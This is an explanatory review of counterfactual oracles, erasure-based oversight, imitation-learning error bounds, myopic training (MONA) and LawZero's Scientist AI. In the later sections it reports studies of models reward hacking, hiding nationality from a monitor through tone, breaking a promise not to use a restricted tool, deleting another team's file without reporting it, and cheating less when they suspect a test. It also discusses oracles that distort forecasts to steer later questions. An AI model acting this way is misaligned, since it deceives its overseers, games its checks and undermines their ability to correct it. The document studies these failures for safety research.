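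In the same discussion, he compared his entry with cousin_it's proposal to predict a message that people would send to their past selves. The two ideas can do much the same things, because the committee in his version could recommend showing the operator a message, and the people in cousin_it's could use their message to recommend an action. The only difference he saw was that his version connects the oracle directly to the machinery, so the agent can act faster, while cousin_it's keeps a real person between the answer and the action.

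That person matters because someone who reads "destroy batch 40" can go and look at the batch first. But a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each order can check only 96 in an eight-hour shift, and the script gives more than a thousand a day.

### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano had already described much the same arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each decision, a machine flips a coin that lands heads with a small probability, such as 0.001 per cent. If the coin lands heads, the machine consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and uses the prediction as though the person had said it.

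One person can then oversee many machines, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine makes in seconds. Christiano thought even a democracy could fill the role, since the machines would not have to wait for the vote. To show why people are needed, he gives the example of a program that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise. The program might buy something that is about to be frozen, or that causes legal or ethical trouble. A good prediction of the overseer would include objections to such purchases that nobody had written into the program.

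Christiano also allows the person to answer long after the decision. By then the machine has acted on its prediction, so the person should judge from a record of the situation as it was. Seeing what happened next may influence the person, and the prediction would then affect the answer it is scored against. Wei Dai's version avoids this because the script carries out the committee's real order.

Both versions keep the guarantee of random selection, that graded cases don't differ systematically from ungraded ones. This is especially valuable in a run, because the system's own actions determine which situations it meets. After a year, the depot might hold drugs that the pharmacists would never have bought by themselves, and the records of their past decisions would contain nothing similar. Erasures still cover these situations, because they interrupt the run wherever it has got to. Write sₜ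 for the situation at step t, oₜ for the predicted order and Eₜ for an erasure:

P(sₜ, oₜ | Eₜ) = P(sₜ, oₜ)

The random device ignores both the situation and the prediction, so at every step the expected error rate is the same for hidden orders as for the orders the script carries out. On Arbital, Christiano recalls that he once expected training with human judges to be unsuitable for defining correct behaviour in sophisticated AI systems, but counterfactual oversight largely removed the narrow versions of that worry for him.

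However, the guarantee doesn't give the error rate. If n graded orders all match, the operators can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A year without a mismatch at the depot provides 470 matches, which is still compatible with an error rate of one order in 157, or about one error every two and a half hours. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the depot would need about 30,000 matches with no mismatches, which would take 64 years.

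Christiano points out that a sophisticated predictor needs few direct observations. Anyone who has heard a person ask others to be careful with some boxes can guess that the person would object to dropping them. This is a good reason to expect the oracle to learn quickly, but the operators still need the graded cases to check whether it has. He also suggests that many similar systems could share their data. If 64 depots used the same oracle, they could collect 30,000 graded orders in a year.

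Rare errors can matter a lot if they all favour the same outcome. Wei Dai worried that an approximate prediction of a human might turn out to be a prediction of a human-like agent with non-human values. Suppose the oracle gets 1 order in 200 wrong, always in favour of one supplier. The yearly check would show two or three mismatches, while the depot would place more than 2,000 wrong orders.

### How errors compound

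It would be simpler to train a system on records of the pharmacists' past decisions and then let it run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go badly wrong. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and δ the chance of an error at each step in the kinds of situation the expert used to meet. In the worst case, a single error leads to unfamiliar situations in which the system gets every later step wrong. An error at the first step then costs T steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

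δ · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = δ · T(T + 1)/2

The number of wrong steps grows with the square of T, the number of steps in the run. For a run of 1,000 steps with an error rate δ of 1 in 10,000, it comes to about 50. Ross and colleagues give a general bound of T²δ, which is 100 in this example.

The bound is better if δ is the error rate in the situations that the system itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the whole run is then at most

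u · T · δ

If the expert can correct any error with a loss of one step, u is 1 and the expected loss is only 0.1 steps per run.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations that the system's own actions lead to. The system acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the system trains again on all the data so far. In a kart-racing game, a controller that copied a person's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on, because the laps contained little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a system that copied the expert often got stuck right in front of one.

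Erasures have the same effect, except that the committee labels a random sample of situations instead of all of them. The advantage also appears in language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair software, using a larger model as the teacher. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 22.9 per cent of the test tasks after copying the teacher's runs, and 27.3 per cent after training with DAgger, on runs in which it took some of the steps itself. They also compared the small model's choices with the teacher's in situations that the small model had reached. The gap stayed small with DAgger, but with copying it shrank at first and then widened as training went on.

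Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying from records can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth in T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner must also train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability.

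A committee is unlikely to be that consistent. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts are inconsistent, although it becomes linear under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. They also prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the expert along the system's own path can't improve on copying, but they think it probably helps in practice.

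The pharmacists may also know things that aren't in the file. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that could see only part of their surroundings, in simulated control tasks of 50 to 450 steps. The performance lost by copying grew strongly with the length of the task, and faster than the performance lost with DAgger.

### Errors that nobody can undo

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10 per cent of runs of 1,000 steps contain at least one error (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The depot gets through 1,000 steps in 17 hours. If the error is an order for too many bandages, the next few orders can compensate. But suppose the oracle wrongly predicts that the pharmacists would destroy a batch of vials, and the batch is the region's only supply of a snake antivenom. The chance that an erasure hides that order is 1 in 1,000. The oracle may learn from later erasures not to repeat the mistake,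 but the antivenom would already be destroyed.

In the linear bound, such an error makes u large. If one wrong step can spoil all the remaining steps, u is as large as T, and the bound uTδ becomes T²δ again. Sampling along the system's own path then gives no better bound than copying from records.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly applies only where it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, and it relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady while a system is in use.

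The depot could reduce the danger by having the real pharmacists review every order to destroy something. This would add little work if such orders were rare. But somebody would have to list the irreversible actions in advance, and some of them look ordinary. For example, if the depot cancels its contract with the only factory that makes a drug, the factory may close.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

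A system could instead decide for itself when to consult the committee. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such a system for an environment that never resets, even during training. They note that earlier theory covered only tasks that learners can restart from the beginning. The depot has no equivalent of returning the kart to the middle of the track after every fall.

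Their imitator starts with a large collection of models of the person it imitates, and uses Bayes' rule to update how probable each one is. At each step it considers only the leading models, which are those whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models ranked no lower. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person:

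P(action a) = min (leading models π) π(a | history)

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ P(action a)

Suppose one leading model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the pharmacists approving a purchase and 10 per cent to their refusing, while another assigns 60 and 40 per cent. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks the pharmacists with probability 0.3. If any leading model assigns zero probability to the pharmacists destroying the antivenom, the imitator can't destroy it without asking them.

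Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the person for help less and less often, that its behaviour very probably approaches the person's, and that events which would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. In their toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations don't suit them. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the human agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

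The proofs need three assumptions. The collection must contain an exact model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers must set α well below that model's initial probability, which they can only estimate. For the result about unlikely events, the world must also respond the same way whether the imitator or the person chose an action. At the depot, this last assumption would fail if suppliers noticed that a script places the orders and raised their prices.

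The bounds are also very loose. In the travel-agency example, if all the models start equally probable, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but that sum could never exceed 32,768 in a run of this length. The bound on bad events would be informative only for events whose probability, with the human agent in charge, has more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The theorems show that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, and the toy run suggests that such imitation can work far better than they guarantee.

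Having the system ask a human when it is unsure helps with rare dangers that random erasures would almost always miss. But the operators still need the erasures to estimate the error rate, because the cases the system asks about are not a random sample.

### Accurate predictions of fallible people

According to *Human in counterfactual loop*, if the predictor is strong, people can trace any failure either to the predictor or to a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. But a script gives orders much faster than real overseers do, so it makes their mistakes more often. If the pharmacists give ten orders a day, a lapse they make once in 10,000 orders happens about every three years. A script that faithfully reproduces their behaviour makes the same lapse about once a week.

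Scale can also turn a reasonable order into a harmful one. Suppose a factory that makes an antibiotic burns down, and pharmacists would respond by ordering a double supply. If 40 hospital groups use similar systems, all 40 place double orders within a minute, leaving nothing for anyone else. Real committees would have ordered over several days, and the wholesaler would have started making phone calls after the first dozen orders. The erasures would reveal no errors, because each system correctly predicted what its pharmacists would order.

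A long run also becomes hard for its overseers to follow. After a month, the file contains roughly 40,000 orders, and pharmacists with two hours to decide would have to read more than five a second. They will have to rely on a summary, and whoever writes it will have a great deal of influence over what they order. If the oracle writes it, the oracle regains that influence. If the pharmacists took a week for each decision instead, the script would be working only 9 per cent of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the summary of a grant to Christiano, lists oversight of matters too complex for people to judge unaided as one of two problems to solve, along with harm from wrong predictions.

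In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction. Their case is strongest for imitators in familiar settings, because an imitator that suddenly gained enormous power would have few records of ordinary people in that position to learn from. Erasures would provide some evidence. If the depot came to control a country's medicines, the next erasure would put the real pharmacists in charge of them, and the oracle would learn how they use that power, including any abuse of it.

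A predicted committee also has limited abilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that predicting humans can yield work that no known person could produce, but not work beyond any conceivable human. Operators who want more might reward a system for saving money and penalise it for departing from the pharmacists' predicted behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty is unreliable when the prediction comes from a Bayesian model of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the model still assigns some probability to actions the pharmacists would never take, and a system rewarded for savings may choose one.

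## Whether training produces an oracle with the right motive

The three oracle designs need a system that pursues its reward exactly as stated and for one episode only, even though a system rewarded for saving money becomes dangerous by pursuing its reward too well. BoMAI's algorithm has the required aim built in, but designers can't write that aim into a neural network. They choose the examples, the scoring formula and the training method, and have to work with whatever system results.

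### Incentives and selection

In the discussion of *Contest*, Christiano objects to arguments from incentives because proving that manipulation earns no reward helps only if the system is trying to earn reward. This objection applies to all three designs. An argument from selection has to show that, of all the models a training method could produce, it will produce one that doesn't manipulate.

Suppose two models give identical answers to a thousand erased questions, but one aims to be accurate on the current question and the other over the coming year. Developers who pick the model with the best record have no reason to prefer either. Hubinger made this point about gradient descent after noticing that one of his own changes to the loss would not change training at all. He thought that most trained systems with aims of their own would care about more than the erased cases. His proposal therefore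 needed the very strong assumption that designers can decide what a system aims for.

Wei Dai gave a reason for more optimism in the comments on his own post. A model that gives up accuracy now to get easier questions later has a higher current loss, and the gradient comes from that loss. He expected a far-sighted model to have some parameters that control how far ahead it looks, so training would keep lowering them until the model was fully myopic.

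A small calculation shows how both can be right. Let w be the weight a model gives to later episodes, and k the influence it expects its answer to have on them. Suppose the honest answer is 6 and the model answers 6 + wk. Its extra squared error in this episode is (wk)², which has a slope of 2wk² with respect to w. Gradient descent therefore shrinks w towards 0 if k is 1, but leaves w unchanged if k is 0, because the slope is then 0.

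Training therefore discourages far-sightedness only on questions whose answers could affect later ones. Historical records contain no such questions. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is a plausible default for oracles trained on records, but that nobody can guarantee it or check for it with current methods. Random erasures work better because they select questions from the run itself, and the oracle gets no sign that nobody will read its answer. If it answers 6.5 to influence what comes next, it loses 0.25 whenever an erasure occurs.

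Other training methods can favour far-sightedness even if each update depends on only one episode. Ofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, imagined a method that leaves a network unchanged after a success and replaces all its parameters with random ones after a failure. Suppose a myopic network succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a far-sighted one, which also steers towards easier questions, succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The myopic network lasts 10 episodes on average and the far-sighted one lasts 100. If random replacement produces both kinds equally often, the far-sighted kind will be in use 91 per cent of the time.

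Ofer later agreed that the argument doesn't carry over to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary methods. Hubinger gave the example of population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and keep the most successful. Another participant replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward within each episode.

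This still leaves Hubinger's main worry, that training may produce far-sighted systems more easily. Many systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning) learn to value later rewards within an episode, but only up to a boundary the developers set. If actions in one episode can affect the next, Hubinger thought a system would naturally generalise to valuing rewards beyond that boundary. Wei Dai answered that an oracle trained on labelled examples needn't have several steps per episode. But he also thought a system could acquire the wrong aim in so many ways that researchers should work on the general problem instead of blocking each failure separately.

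### What changes when answers lead to further questions

A wrapper changes k from zero to a positive value. Suppose a housing association has a script that asks an oracle every evening how likely an old lift is to break down the next day. If the answer is 0.6 or more, the script permanently takes the lift out of service and asks about a modern lift from then on. The old lift breaks down on 30 per cent of days and the modern one on 2 per cent.

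An honest forecast for the old lift has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Answering 0.6 adds 0.09 to that error but leads the script to choose the modern lift, for which the expected error is about 0.02. An oracle that minimises its total error over the next 100 evenings therefore answers 0.6, because this adds 0.09 once and avoids about 19 in total. Only erased answers count, but this shrinks the increase and the reduction by almost the same factor. A myopic oracle answers 0.3, so the tenants keep the old lift, which works on most days.

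If a caretaker only wrote the forecasts in a notebook, the far-sighted oracle would gain nothing by exaggerating. It would also answer 0.3, so developers who tested it this way would see no difference until they connected the script.

Rubi and Johannes describe two far-sighted aims that both fit the training data. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error does best if people stop asking. Hiding some answers doesn't rule out either aim, because a counterfactual oracle can distort its forecast of the world where its answer is hidden to get better questions in the world where people read it.

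Rubi and Johannes also describe an oracle that doesn't maximise anything and just reports the probabilities it has estimated, which would do equally well in training. They see some reason to expect training to produce this kind of oracle, because maximising a score takes further calculation after the estimates are made, and under a proper scoring rule that calculation doesn't improve the training score. Such an oracle would answer 0.3 for the old lift whatever the script did next.

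### Training one step at a time

The best experimental evidence on short-sighted training comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied agents that take several steps, and asked whether training could stop them from learning harmful plans that people fail to notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step in light of all the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action in situation sᵢ only by

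r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and gave both methods the same feedback.

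A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's hardly changed.

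The third environment is a small grid on which an agent must push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data that DeepMind released, that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA led to cheating in none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

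These results support Wei Dai's side of the argument. The models trained with MONA sometimes tried cheating strategies that spanned two steps, and training didn't reinforce them. But the experiments tested whether short-sighted training creates such a strategy, not whether it removes one a model already has. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA takes away the training incentive for such plans, but a model may pursue them for another reason, such as a character its developers have given it.

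MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Another drawback is that an agent won't learn an excellent plan if its overseer can't appreciate it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

### Approval that depends on results

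The most relevant result for a wrapper came from a change to the loan experiment. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model instead of an overseer, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as approval. The model being trained still optimised only its own step, but it again learned to convey nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to it.

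A railway makes the same mistake if it grades BoMAI's timetable by spring passenger figures. Like BoMAI, MONA needs people to judge each answer before they see its results.

An overseer who judges in advance must also judge accurately. Heath replaced DeepMind's exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on recorded play. The best version produced no cheating but led to the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs were mostly single attempts with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

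### Models that follow the grader

MONA's experiments measured what models did, so they can't show whether a model was pursuing its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tried to test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training.

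They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If a version cares about the grader, its two copies should behave differently, even though nobody mentions the grader during the test.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 per cent if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and other authorities disagreed about harmless matters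 of style.

Reinforcement learning seems able to produce systems that pursue their reward, and to strengthen that tendency as training continues. This is a problem for most approaches to safety, but it partly helps proofs about an oracle's incentives, because they apply only to systems that pursue their reward.

But these models followed what they *believed* the grader rewarded, and the researchers changed that belief with a set of false documents. If a counterfactual oracle came to believe that its grade depended on published forecasts coming true, it might announce 10.5 for the company that makes 6 without a forecast, although the real scoring rule favours 6. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a case where a small cue was enough. Asked for a random odd number, a late version of the model answered 4 after noticing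 a stray line of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

The study doesn't settle whether the models seek the grader's approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other aim from further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later post by members of the team, says that all their results fit both explanations, though current models probably seek approval for its own sake. The second explanation would undermine Wei Dai's argument about gradients, because a system that understood its training could answer 6 every time to avoid correction, leaving no extra loss to push w down.

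A similar gap exists within an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that seek reward for a whole episode from models that seek it for a single action, and predicts that they will usually behave the same. This applies Hubinger's 2019 point to current models. To tell the two kinds of model apart, developers would have to find unusual cases where the two aims lead to different answers.

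### Optimisation without further training

A wrapper can also change an oracle's behaviour without changing its parameters. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described how feedback loops can lead language models to optimise at run time. The model's next input includes its earlier outputs and their effects, which it can use to do better by some measure. The housing association's script would create such a loop if every new question listed past forecasts and what the script did after each one.

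Recent evidence suggests that such a record can strongly affect what agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, that worked on shared problems and could read their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent did.

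When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, marking it as rejected, most agents still copied it. The habit also carried over to new problems. Given an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen a successful cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record earlier.

Vaid's agents submitted solutions instead of forecasts, and copying a teammate is different from planning ahead. An oracle could copy its own past mistakes without caring about any later episode. Such copying is still a problem for any argument that looks only at training, because an oracle that finished training with the right motive may behave differently once its history has a thousand entries. Erasures help detect this change because they test the oracle with whatever history it has at that point. The operators could also clear the history before every question, but the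 oracle would then know nothing about how the run had gone.

### How often agents game their grading

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that Gray Swan, a security company, uses to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

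Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 20 models as of early December 2026. The table gives five of them, and the last is as Faisal reports it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even the lowest cheating rate matters for a wrapper that runs all day. If an agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, there is a 55 per cent chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 tasks.

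In the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) draws a conclusion about a model's motive in higher-stakes settings from how it behaves when little is at stake. That seems a reasonable warning about a model that cheats in most runs, but a low rate is harder to interpret. An oracle motivated only by its score would cheat whenever cheating raised the score and carried no penalty. If GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, it may have a motive other than the score, or it may expect to get caught. The first possibility is welcome in an assistant, but the oracle proofs don't cover a system with other aims.

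There is some evidence that some models cheat less when they expect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a benchmark can understate how often a model cheats when it doesn't expect a test.

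Cheating is also easy to miss. peralice at first mistook some of Fable's cheating for automatic grading errors, because the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search its transcripts for broken rules, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search may miss cases.

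None of these tests measures whether an agent would give up reward in one task to gain it in another. The closest evidence is the July incident that METR investigated, in which some agents risked their own task to help the group.

### Which premises have support

The evidence differs a great deal from one premise to the next:

| Premise | Evidence from trained systems |
|---|---|
| Training each step separately doesn't teach plans that span steps | Supported in Farquhar and colleagues' three small environments, if approval doesn't depend on results |
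| The system pursues its reward | Some support from the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested, but they followed their beliefs about the grader, even false ones |
| Behaviour stays the same as a run's history grows | Counter-evidence from Vaid, though not from oracles |
| The system disregards later episodes | No direct test, and the July incident counts against it for agents |
| Random erasures remove far-sightedness that a system already has | Untested in large models |

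The fourth premise matters most for a wrapper, and researchers could test it by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of an oracle on documents saying that high forecasts lead to easier questions later, and a second copy on documents saying that low forecasts do, then have both forecast the same breakdowns. If the oracle is myopic, the two copies would give the same probabilities, but if it is far-sighted, the first would raise its probabilities and the second would lower them.

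A null result would be less informative, because the oracle might have recognised the test or learned the documents too weakly to use them. The follow-up post reports that models often failed to bring up such facts while working on a hard task, although they could recite them when asked. Training on the documents may also change a model in unintended ways, so the copies may no longer share the original's motives.

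## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals inside an acting system

The earlier oracles pursue a reward, and their designers try to ensure that steering the world doesn't increase it. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor without goals and to put every decision about what to do into readable code around it. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind the project, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio, Oliver Richardson and colleagues published the formal argument for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in June 2026 and revised it in July.

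The predictor, Q, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q returns a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A second network, the Explainer, suggests relevant intermediate statements, and Q estimates how likely each one is. The wrapper, which LawZero calls the scaffold, sends the questions, selects which answers to release and, in a system that acts, plans the actions.

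LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses "explicit agency" for what results when someone wraps a system in a loop. "Implicit agency" is goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. The design allows explicit agency in the scaffold but aims to keep implicit agency out of Q.

### Training on a fixed dataset

A model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate people, including people who deceive others. LawZero therefore records most text in its training data only as something somebody said. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the data as facts. For everything else, Q has to estimate from all the evidence whether the claim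 is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into this form must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

Training aims to make Q match the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from the fixed dataset and a broad prior over possible explanations of the world. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly, so Q approximates it. Training must be consequence-invariant, which means that nobody may reward a version of Q, or prefer it to another, because of what its answers lead to.

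The operators of a counterfactual oracle have to create its training cases by hiding answers while people are using the system, which is why the hotel's pricing script kept halting. Q learns from existing records, so the script would never have to halt.

A predictor trained only on old records could fail to account for the effects of its own answers. Q must therefore also predict what would happen if the scaffold announced a particular answer q, written do(answer = q). For the company that makes a profit of 6 without a forecast, Q's probabilities should imply a profit of 7.8 if the scaffold announces 6, whereas a counterfactual oracle would report only the profit without a forecast.

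These questions are hard to learn to answer from a fixed dataset, because it contains no reactions to answers that Q hasn't yet given. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the answers are accurate is an open problem. Erasure has an advantage here, because hiding an answer shows what happens when nobody reads it.

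Q also stops learning once people start using it. If the hotel trade changes, the developers have to retrain Q with new observations added to the dataset. They can include the results of Q's earlier answers as ordinary evidence, but they must not keep whichever version of Q earned the hotel the most money. This rule could be hard to enforce outside a laboratory. If hotels renew their contracts with the predictors that made them money, they will be selecting predictors by their consequences, even if developers never do so in training.

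### A random walk that forecasts can push

To define consequence invariance exactly, Bengio and colleagues consider relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Write σ for such a relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If two futures are interchangeable given everything that has happened so far, the predictor must treat them alike.

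In one example, a counter z starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the real probability. Every forecast in this range is self-confirming, so the predictor could choose forecasts that push the counter towards a target and still give the correct probability every time.

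The relevant relabelling swaps left and right. Write b(z) for the announced probability of a step to the right, minus 1/2. Invariance then requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

To hold the counter near +5, a predictor would have to output 3/4 everywhere below 5, including at 3 and −3. Then b(3) and b(−3) would both be 1/4, but the rule requires b(−3) to be −1/4, so an invariant predictor that pushes the counter right at 3 must push it left at −3. At 0 it must output 1/2, so the counter is as likely to end up near −5 as near +5.

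The predictor's announcements can still steer the counter towards 0. Suppose the predictor announces 1/4 whenever the counter is above 0 and 3/4 whenever it is below. Then b(3) is −1/4 and b(−3) is 1/4, as the rule requires, and the counter will spend about 78 per cent of its time within one step of 0. If the predictor always announced 1/2, the counter's position after 10,000 steps would have a standard deviation of 100.

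Suppose the counter is one party's lead over another in the polls, and the two parties are otherwise interchangeable. Invariance stops the predictor from favouring either party, but not from keeping them level for years. Real parties also have different histories, and the rule applies only to futures that are equally likely given the past and the prior.

A variant of the example removes the special position. The counter moves around a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely. An invariant predictor then can't steer towards any of them.

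A partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be invariant. Training must treat a predictor that steers towards +5 the same way as its mirror image, which steers towards −5. This requirement doesn't make either predictor rare, so the safety argument needs a separate claim about how many predictors steer towards something harmful.

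### Choosing among self-confirming predictions

Before it releases an answer, the scaffold looks for a value that will still be right after people read it. For a question y in context x, this means

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

If several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold has to choose one by an explicit rule that people have audited. The rule may be to choose the value with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the petrol example, where forecasts of 2 and 60 per cent are both self-confirming, the scaffold could announce 2 per cent because that forecast leaves more people with petrol.

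Sometimes no value stays accurate once someone acts on it, as with the government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast is above one half. The scaffold can then choose the value with the smallest error. If distancing cuts the chance of a major outbreak from 0.9 to 0.1, that value is 0.5, which is still off by 0.4.

LawZero's writers have suggested different rules for choosing a prediction. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits the least about the future. Choosing the safest prediction, by contrast, deliberately takes consequences into account. Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to exploit the choice between predictions, and the set-valued answer he proposes would remove that choice.

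For the petrol stations, the smallest set that meets Heitzig's conditions contains only the answer 2 per cent, because that is also what happens without a forecast. A variant that must include every self-confirming answer would report a range from 2 to 60 per cent, which wouldn't help drivers much. Choosing the safer forecast seems reasonable when everyone agrees which outcome is worse. For an election or a share price, people will disagree about what counts as safe, and whoever writes the rule will influence the result.

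### When the scaffold withholds an answer

The scaffold also uses Q as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H, and Q estimates its probability if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold compares the two in log-odds, where

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If c is the context, the increase in risk from releasing q is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no answer))

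Negative values count as zero. If Δ is at least α, a threshold set in advance, the scaffold gives no answer.

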